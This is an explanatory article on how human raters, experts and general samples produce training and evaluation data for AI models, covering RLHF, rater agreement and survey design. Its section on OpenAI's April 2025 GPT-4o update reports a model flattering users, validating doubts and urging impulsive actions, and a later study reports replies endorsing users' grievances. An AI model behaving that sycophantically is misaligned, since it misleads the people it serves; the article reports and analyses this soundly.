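# General samples, skilled raters and subject-matter experts in the human data work behind frontier AI models

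## The work and the three groups of people who do it

In human data work, people are paid to produce examples, judgements and corrections that AI companies use to train and test their models. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the next stage, post-training, developers train it further on material that people have made for the purpose. Most human data work is used for post-training or for testing models.

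Many of the people who do this work are recruited and managed for AI developers by companies called vendors. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The industry commonly sorts people into three groups. A general sample consists of people recruited, without a skill test, to represent a population of users or citizens. Skilled raters need no particular profession, but they have passed tests of judgement and apply written guidelines. Subject-matter experts have knowledge of a field, verified through credentials, work history or examination. Much of the public information about these groups comes from vendors, who usually stand to gain when a customer decides that a task needs scarcer people.

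### What people are asked to produce

In the best-known task, the preference comparison, a person reads a prompt and two or more outputs from a model and marks which output is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, but the developers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Comparisons became popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The winning answer may still be wrong, because if both answers contain errors, the rater picks the less bad one.

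Writing a demonstration is more demanding, because the person writes the answer the model should have given. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For the first version, contractors also had to invent prompts, because customers of the older GPT-3 model seldom typed instructions to it.

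More recent work often concerns the standard that a person or program will use to grade an answer. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a legal memo or an advertisement. For The Verge's *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers in the supply chain that tries to provide standards for such work. Some write rubrics, which are usually weighted lists of criteria for a good response. Others grade the rubrics, or use them to grade model outputs. Others write the reference answer, which workers call a "golden output", and some then write out every step they took to reach it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Clients sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model cannot yet handle, so workers must first find a prompt that makes it fail. One worker found this surprisingly hard, because a model may solve advanced physics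 problems and then recommend changing trains between lines that do not connect.

In one form of safety test, called red teaming, people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In the other, people judge how harmful an output is, or whether it has manipulated them. Prolific, a British platform that began by supplying participants to academic researchers, sells both, according to its *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human*. The wording of a harm question matters. OpenAI's contractors at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

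The newest of these tasks is reviewing the steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, sometimes using software tools hundreds of times. In The AI Report's *Enzo Blindow, Prolific* (2026), Blindow, who runs data and AI at Prolific, said that reviewers must judge whether the agent called the right tool, went down dead ends, reached the goal and acted safely. The reviewer may also supply a "golden trace", an exemplary record of the whole task. When developers want a judgement on each step, they often ask reviewers to label it correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert points out that such a label applies only to the step itself. A correct step can still fail to bring the agent closer to its goal, so judging the agent's choice of route requires a separate question. In *For Frontier AI Labs*, the vendor HumanSignal accordingly offers expert grades on efficiency and safety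 as well as correctness and reasoning.

### From a rater's click to a trained model

InstructGPT is an old system, but its developers documented unusually well how human judgement shapes a model's behaviour. The process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a prompt and several answers from the model. Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine answers, because one ranking yields many comparisons. Four answers make six pairs, and nine make 36. For each pair, the developers stored the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer.

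They use such records to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it produces a single number, the score or "reward", for any prompt and answer. Call the two scores rA and rB. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns them into the probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every score would not change them. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing until someone sets a zero point. OpenAI set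 it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(winner beats loser), using the natural logarithm. If the contractor chose A, the penalty is 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 when it scores A one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores B one point higher. An algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset, which in OpenAI's case covered 33,000 prompts. Since every score depends on the same parameters, one choice between A and B also changes the scores of answers that no person has read.

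In the last stage, the language model answers another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model, because too much training on the scores tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

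RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. But wherever developers use it, the choice of raters matters, because the formula gives each answer only one score. If half of the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, as it would be if every rater had tossed a coin. The reward model therefore doesn't record that the raters were divided, and if one side makes up a larger share of raters than of users, the scores will favor that side's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

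### How often raters agree

The simplest check on judgements of this kind is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about the same as the 73% among researchers who compared outputs in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself because two people who guess will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

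kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on 25% of items and both pick right on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which means the raters achieved 60% of the agreement available beyond chance. Now suppose the same raters screen outputs for safety, and again agree on 80% of them, but each marks 90% as safe. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is slightly below zero. When raters screen for rare events, such as dangerous outputs, a high agreement rate can therefore be very little evidence that their judgments are reliable.

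Raters can disagree because of errors or because they want different things, and which is more likely depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes disagreement on seemingly simple tasks to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by participants or administrators. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course by three survey researchers, one of whom works at Prolific, distinguishes labelling, which tends to be objective (is there a car in this picture?), from feedback, which tends to be subjective (which response is better?). More training should reduce disagreement on objective questions, but on subjective ones it may only teach raters to repeat the developer's opinion.

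High agreement does not show that raters are good. OpenAI hired a separate set of contractors from the same vendors without giving them its screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The unscreened contractors may have shared a shortcut. Raters who always choose the longer answer, for example, would agree often.

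### General samples, skilled raters and subject-matter experts

The work moved from anonymous crowdworkers to tested raters and then to professionals. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led a team that hired thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the images in ImageNet, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. Judging written answers required more careful selection, and the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT had all done well on a screening test. By early 2025, Dzieza reports, the industry worried that this kind of grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful, and developers began paying professionals of all types to define good work in their own fields. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI cut about 500 jobs, telling staff that it no longer needed most of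 its "generalist AI tutor positions", and announced a tenfold increase in specialists, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). But xAI had paused that specialist hiring by June 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*. Jemma White, chief operating officer of Prolific, which is well placed to profit from such a shift, expects demand to turn from credentials towards personality and cultural understanding, as she told Asplund in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*.

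The groups are best defined by what their judgements are meant to establish. A general sample establishes how a population reacts to an output, skilled raters whether it meets a written standard, and subject-matter experts whether it is correct according to their field. For a chatbot's answer about whether two medicines are safe together, a general sample can show how many readers understand the answer and how many would act on it. Skilled raters can check that it addresses the question, keeps to the requested length and includes the warnings that the guidelines require. A pharmacist can tell whether the medicines interact. Adding more people of one kind does not make up for the absence of another, because a thousand lay readers may all find a wrong dose plausible and a pharmacist is a poor judge of how a worried patient will read the reply.

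Prolific, for example, sells access to all three groups on one platform. Customers can filter ordinary participants by demographic and other attributes. Prolific separately offers "AI taskers", described in its *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, and "domain experts", described in its *Domain Experts*.

| Group | What the judgement should establish | Prolific's product | How people qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
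| General sample | How a population reacts | Participants, including samples matched to census data | Identity and quality checks, but no test of skill |
| Skilled rater | Whether an output meets a standard | AI taskers | Tests of fact-checking, comparative reasoning or writing; for image, video and audio work, experience on the platform |
| Subject-matter expert | Whether an output is correct in a field | Domain experts in languages, science and technology, programming, healthcare, online safety and senior professions | Tests in the claimed subject, plus review of credentials and work history |

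White told Asplund that Prolific had around 200,000 active participants and that just over 5,000 of them, or roughly one in forty, were in the tested group of qualified AI taskers.

### Other ways of sorting the work

Prolific also markets three categories of work, behaviour, taste and judgement, based on the question a developer is asking. Behaviour is what people do, such as the clicks and decisions of somebody completing a task on a website. Taste concerns whether an output is good, and judgement means evaluation against a standard where a wrong call has consequences. These categories do not correspond to the three groups of people. For judgement alone, Prolific's *For gaps that automation can't fix* recommends qualified evaluators, credential-checked experts and representative populations, which covers all three groups. Behaviour may involve no grader, because the product is the record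 of what the person did. Prolific adds that most such work draws on all three categories.

Taste is the least settled of these terms. Prolific first describes it as "what resonates", a subjective preference with no single correct answer, and later on the same page as the sense that an answer is genuinely good, not just preferred. Finding out what resonates in Brazil requires a sample of Brazilians, but telling good work from work that is merely liked requires people with a record of good judgment. The word taste is most useful for this second ability. Blindow told The AI Report that nobody has worked out what defines taste.

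Eckman and colleagues sort by the supply of labour instead. Their list has crowdworkers, who are fast and cheap but vary in quality and training; domain experts, who are good, expensive and scarce; researchers and graduate students, who label small academic datasets; and large language models. It has no separate category for skilled raters. Prolific, Scale AI and Surge AI all appear under crowdworkers, even though Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators among its people. Their course recommends that all annotators pass a set of gold items (tasks with known answers) before starting. Their list is better for planning a budget because it includes the option of using no people. The three-way split is more useful for deciding what a finished dataset can support, because it ties each group to a kind of claim.

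The division into three groups is a convention, and the groups overlap in practice. A general sample may include a doctor. Prolific's image annotators qualify through experience on the platform, not a test, so they fit the definition of a skilled rater only loosely. An expert programmer may have no verifiable licence or degree. Prolific justifies higher pay for AI taskers and for domain experts in the same words, saying that both have "verified experience and/or have passed targeted skill assessments". OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were skilled raters because a screening test selected them, but the test partly measured sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. In effect, about 40 people were expected to anticipate reactions that a general sample would have reported directly.

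Employers also move people between these groups. Google's contractor GlobalLogic divides its workers into "generalist raters" and "super raters", according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In December 2024, Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported that GlobalLogic reviewers had previously been told to skip questions about Google's Gemini model that were outside their expertise, but now had to rate such answers anyway.

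## Deciding whose judgement a task needs

When developers ask people whether an answer is good, they are usually asking several questions, and each may need different people, so it helps to separate the questions before recruiting anyone. The choice of group for each question depends on four things: whether it has an answer that somebody can check, whose reaction or standard settles it, whether an ordinary reader could notice the likely errors, and how serious the consequences of a wrong label would be.

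Suppose a person with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take their newly prescribed methotrexate tablets. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal. The chatbot's developer wants to know whether patients understand the answer, whether it follows the company's guidelines on style and safety, and whether the dose is right.

| What the developer wants to know | A question to put to raters | Who should answer |
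|---|---|---|
| Do patients understand the answer? | On which days would you take the tablets? | A general sample of people who might take the drug |
| Does it follow the guidelines? | Does it tell the user when to call a doctor? | Skilled raters |
| Is the dose right? | Are the amount and the schedule right for this patient? | Clinicians |

### Applying the four tests

The dose can be checked against the schedule in the drug's prescribing information. If the developer wants to grade thousands of similar answers, a clinician can write the reference answer once, and cheaper raters or a program can compare each output with it. Readers' understanding can also be checked, and asking them what they would do is more informative than asking whether they understood. A reader who plans to take a tablet every day after reading a correct answer has misunderstood it, even if they call it perfectly clear.

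Other qualities, such as a reassuring tone, have no correct answer to check against, so somebody's reaction or standard has to settle them. Patients are the authority on whether a reply reassures them, provided that the sample resembles the patient population and not just people who sign up for online surveys. The company is the authority on its own guidelines, so a rater who thinks that chatbots give too many warnings must still check for the required ones, and a clinician's opinion carries no extra weight on that point.

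An answer that recommends one methotrexate tablet every morning for arthritis would look normal to most readers, because people take most tablets daily. They would be much more likely to notice a missing explanation or two sentences that contradict each other. With a web search and ten minutes, a careful rater could discover that methotrexate is taken weekly for arthritis. But the right dose also depends on how well the patient's kidneys work, and a rater who doesn't know that has no reason to look it up.

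The harm a wrong label could cause determines how much the developer should spend to avoid one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid about 8 cents per label for German speakers to classify social media comments. Suppose that a lay label for the medicine answer costs the same and a clinician's label costs $5. Suppose also that one answer in 100 gives a wrong dose, and that lay readers miss 60% of these errors and clinicians 5%. Of the ten wrong doses in 1,000 answers, lay readers would catch four on average and clinicians 9.5. Using clinicians would cost about $4,900 more, or roughly $900 for each additional error caught. That is very little to pay for catching a potentially fatal dose, though it would be far too much for catching a clumsy sentence.

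Splitting a judgement can also make raters more consistent. In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked for a single verdict on whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and the raters barely agreed, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.175. In the next pilot, the raters instead answered two yes-or-no questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement was 0.49, though the two pilots used slightly different statistics, so the size of the improvement is approximate. The split also showed that raters agreed more about what a comment referred to than about whether it was hostile.

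In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) divided the work of judging medical answers much as the table does. They took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, and collected an answer to each from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Five licensed physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated the same answers for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on them. Neither group knew which model wrote which answer. Ten people are too few to represent patients in general, but the design asks each group only for judgements it is suited to make.

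### When a crowd majority matches an expert

Developers can sometimes do without experts if the combined verdict of several cheaper raters matches an expert's. Hakimi and colleagues tested this on comments under the TikTok videos of German political parties. Six raters who had passed a 50-item qualification test had to distinguish hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' verdicts, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.73).

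The expert was most useful on comments where the raters disagreed with each other. On the 81 comments where the raters were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96.3% of the time. On the 39 where they split, the expert agreed with the majority 71.8% of the time. A developer who sent only the split comments to the expert would have paid for a third as many expert labels and still found 11 of the 14 comments where the expert disagreed with the majority. There was only one expert, though, and another might have sided with the majority on some of those 11. The six raters were also closer to skilled raters than to a general sample, since two of the eight recruits did not get past qualification.

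The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when a majority helps. If raters make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority of three raters is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If raters make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 27%. So if only four in ten readers would question a daily dose of methotrexate, hiring more of them makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. Real raters also share assumptions, such as the belief that people take tablets daily, so their errors are not independent and a large majority is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest.

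Crowdworkers seem to share a tendency of this kind when they judge empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts, crowdworkers and AI models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions from four rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The median across the questions was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the AI model and the experts, and only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap.

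Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, whatever they wrote. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everybody wishes things were different, which the experts considered dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but others recorded the reply as validating the person's emotions, showing understanding or encouraging the person to say more.

The crowdworkers, who had received an hour of training, matched the experts on one plain question, whether a reply expressed feelings such as warmth or concern. Their kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than any two experts reached with each other. They did less well when asked whether the reply explored the other person's experiences. Their kappa with the experts was then 0.51, while pairs of experts reached between 0.74 and 0.84.

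Lay readers can also miss a particular behaviour even when asked to look for it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once as a friend, once as a therapist and once with no assigned role. Some replies endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that another person was to blame. Two clinically trained raters looked for endorsement in 60 replies, and 94 American adults rated a set of 90 that included those 60. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority caught 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

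The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with average scores between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet across almost 9,000 replies, two AI judges found that the "friend" endorsed people's grievances more than the "therapist" did. A developer therefore could not have learned from high helpfulness scores whether the model was endorsing grievances.

The trained raters' scores can't be treated as correct answers either, because their kappa with each other on endorsement was only 0.40. The two AI judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the trained raters' average score, but an average is steadier than one person's rating, so these figures don't show that the AI judges outperformed the clinicians. Endorsement can also be the right response to someone who has suffered an injustice, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

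Professional training may matter less when raters give only a general impression. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and licensed therapists both scored AI answers to mental health questions higher than therapist-written answers on every quality they rated. A developer who pays for therapists should ask them questions that take a therapist's training to answer.

### Popular prose and good prose

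Trained and general readers can disagree about creative writing without either group being wrong. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes with passages by three AI models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Both the writers and the models had to write up to 450 words in the style of a prize-winning author. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

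When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. These percentages are derived from the study's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. The study divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds, so the ratios look more extreme than the votes were. Their square roots, 0.36 and 1.35, are the ordinary odds.

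General readers hardly agreed about quality (kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers), but their average preference across hundreds of readers clearly favoured the AI writing. Trained readers tended to reject passages that detection software flagged as AI-written, partly because of their clichés, but general readers did not mind them.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages for quality, choosing them 58% and 70% of the time. The groups had originally disagreed about prose that particular models produced with a particular method, so developers cannot assume that the disagreement holds for newer models.

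Which group a developer should ask depends on the product. A company that sells light fiction to a wide audience needs to know what that audience enjoys, and one that builds a tool for literary editors needs the judgement of people like them. Prolific, which sells access to people selected for their discernment, warns that preference data is "easy to collect and easy to game". Discernment, however, is hard to verify. Even the MFA readers were not neutral, because they had written the human passages themselves. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have favoured the habits their training had taught them.

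### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Some of OpenAI's own testers had vague misgivings about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, but OpenAI released it because the evidence from users was favourable. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

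The problem began in training, when OpenAI added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

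Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their feedback and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also held long conversations with the model to check whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave. These testers were closer to skilled raters than to subject-matter experts, since they applied one standard to conversations of every kind. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

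OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

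OpenAI wrote its account in hindsight and did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so the account does not show that companies should trust testers over users. The more useful lesson is that users could report whether they liked a reply, but the company's own standard had to settle whether flattery was acceptable. A user who sees only one conversation and enjoys the praise in it is also unlikely to notice that the model praises everyone. When testers have a vague objection, a developer can turn it into a specific question for skilled raters, such as whether the new version agrees with false statements more often than the old one.

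OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### HelpSteer3 and choosing annotators by task type

Developers seldom publish their rules for assigning people to tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA released both their rules and the resulting 40,476 preference comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions took part, and the requirements they had to meet depended on the task.

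| Type of task | Comparisons | Additional requirement | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI |
| Programming | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated |

Three to five people judged each pair of answers and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use language models. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. Weighted kappa for the resulting dataset was 0.89, which is very high for preferences. Because of the filtering, this is weak evidence of how often qualified people agree when they first read an answer.

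The programming data shows how a well-chosen group can still judge the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons alone and tested it on JudgeBench, which includes pairs of programs where only one is correct. The model chose the correct program 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. A reward model trained only on the smaller STEM dataset scored 66.7%. JudgeBench has just 42 programming pairs, so the gap is five pairs, but the STEM model also did slightly better on the programming questions in another test, RM-Bench.

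Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they had told the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, since these matter in real software, while the tests measured only correctness. If so, the programmers did as they were asked. To control correctness and style separately, a developer would need to collect separate judgements of each, or run the code to check correctness and ask programmers only about the rest.

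The vendor may also affect the results. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the general, STEM and programming tasks, tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual tasks, more often gave milder judgements. Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have trained its annotators to take a firmer position, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. A developer who compares generalists from one vendor with experts from another cannot easily tell whether expertise or the vendor's instructions caused a difference.

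### Using experts to predict public taste, and the public to check facts

Experts' knowledge makes them poor stand-ins for the public on many questions about how people will react, even though they are articulate and consistent. A rheumatologist who reads the methotrexate answer already knows the schedule, so cannot experience the confusion of someone who does not. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated physician-written answers only 2.10 for comprehensibility, while the expert score for the same answers' accuracy was 5.00. The expert scores did not vary at all, which suggests that the physicians' answers may have served as a fixed reference, but the patients' low score is informative by itself.

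Experts may also misjudge how a reply feels to the person who receives it. For some of the conversations in the empathy study, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the support-seekers themselves. On six of nine measures, such as how understood the support-seekers felt, the crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support-seekers may simply have shared a habit of giving generous scores. Even so, a developer who wanted to predict these people's reactions would have got a better prediction from the crowd, at a lower cost than hiring the experts.

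The opposite mistake is to treat public approval as evidence that an answer is true. Across the studies that *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews, patients often valued the additional detail in AI answers, but it took clinicians to identify the inaccurate or harmful ones. In an earlier experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers to medical questions by accuracy. About 100 members of the public then saw a selection of these, mixed with answers by doctors. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, which make fewer errors, but that does not make the remaining errors easier for a lay reader to see.

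The same participants did provide useful evidence about clarity, reporting that they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, with averages of about 4.5 and 4.0 on a five-point scale. The physicians could be biased about accuracy. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know the source saw no significant difference. Developers who hire clinicians to check doses should therefore hide the source of each answer from them.

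## Surveying the general public about model behaviour

Developers can't use gold items to test opinions, because a member of the public who finds a chatbot's reply cold isn't wrong, even if everyone else finds it warm. They can check that each participant is a real person, belongs to the right population and has read the replies. Most of the remaining oversight has to go into choosing the sample and the question.

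Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot British adults prefer. When a user says something false, one version corrects the mistake bluntly and the other leads up to the correction gently.

### Planning the survey

The developer should first write down whose opinion it wants. British adults and current users of the chatbot are different populations, and the people who are easiest to recruit may resemble neither. According to research that Eckman and colleagues summarise, crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone. People who spend much of the day alone may well differ from other people in how they want a chatbot to behave.

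The next step is to choose quotas or strata. With quotas, the developer recruits until it has a set number of people in each group, such as 160 women over 55. With strata, it divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. Online, the two methods look much alike because nobody has a list of all adults to draw from at random. If the developer needs only an overall result, each group's share of the sample should match its share of the population. If it wants to compare groups, it should recruit extra people from the small ones and correct for this afterwards.

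The developer then has to write the question, which should ask about one quality at a time. Eckman and colleagues recommend plain language, consistent scales, on-screen definitions and a pilot with a few people who can explain how they understood the question. Small design choices can change the results. In one experiment their course describes, annotators used five versions of the same labelling task. Depending on the version, they labelled 52% to 59% of the items as offensive language and 27% to 34% as hate speech.

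The survey software should randomise the order of the conversations and which reply appears on the left. People's judgement of one reply may shift towards or away from their judgement of the previous one, and people get tired. Randomising does not prevent these effects, but it spreads them evenly over both versions. The software should also hide the models' names so that people's opinions of the brands don't affect their votes.

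### How many people to ask

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split, so survey designers usually assume that p is 0.5. On that assumption, a sample of 1,067 people has a margin of 3 percentage points. If 54% of them prefer the gentle version, the developer can be fairly confident that most of the population does too. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many people.

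Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. If 100 of the participants are under 25, the margin for that group is 9.8 points. The margin for a difference between two groups is wider still, because both figures are uncertain. If 60% of 100 young people and 48% of 100 older people prefer the gentle version, the gap is 12 points and its margin is about 14, so the two age groups may not differ at all. A developer who wants to report on a subgroup should therefore set that subgroup's sample size first.

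The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for any differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of survey samples against 20 benchmarks. Across the seven samples they show, the average estimated bias ranged from 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points, about two to three times the 3-point margin that the formula gives for a sample of 1,067.

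The developer also needs a varied sample of conversations. If a thousand people all judge the same two replies about the boiling point of water, their answers can show which reply the public prefers, but little about how the public views bluntness in general. Training datasets usually do the opposite, with about three annotators for each of many thousands of items. As Eckman and colleagues point out, three people cannot represent a population, so such a dataset can be representative only as a whole.

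### Weighting the answers

Post-stratification corrects the influence of groups that are too large or too small in the sample. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The figures below are for an invented survey of 1,000 people.

| Age | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Prefer the gentle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 70% |
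| 35–54 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 40% |

Without weights, 58% of the sample prefer the gentle version (0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 40). Weighting each group by its share of the population lowers the figure to 52% (0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 40). Weighting also makes the result less precise, because 200 older people now represent 40% of the population. By the standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted answers give about as much information as 781 unweighted ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.5 points. With that margin, 52% is too close to 50% to show that a majority of the population prefers the gentle version.

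Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the developer has recorded and whose share of the population it knows. If a sample has too few over-55s, for example, the developer can make their answers count for more. But if the over-55s in the sample are keener computer users than most people their age, the weighted result will give too much weight to the views of keen computer users.

An accurate national average can also be the wrong figure to use. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets, which a straight majority may rate as safe although they harm gay people. Even a perfectly weighted survey would reproduce the majority's view, so the developer should report results separately for each subgroup, with margins of error.

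### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied most of these steps on a large scale in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. For their survey, HUMAINE, they asked 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. All three work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells samples of this kind. The company therefore benefits if readers conclude that representative samples reveal what cheaper methods miss, though it has released the data for others to check.

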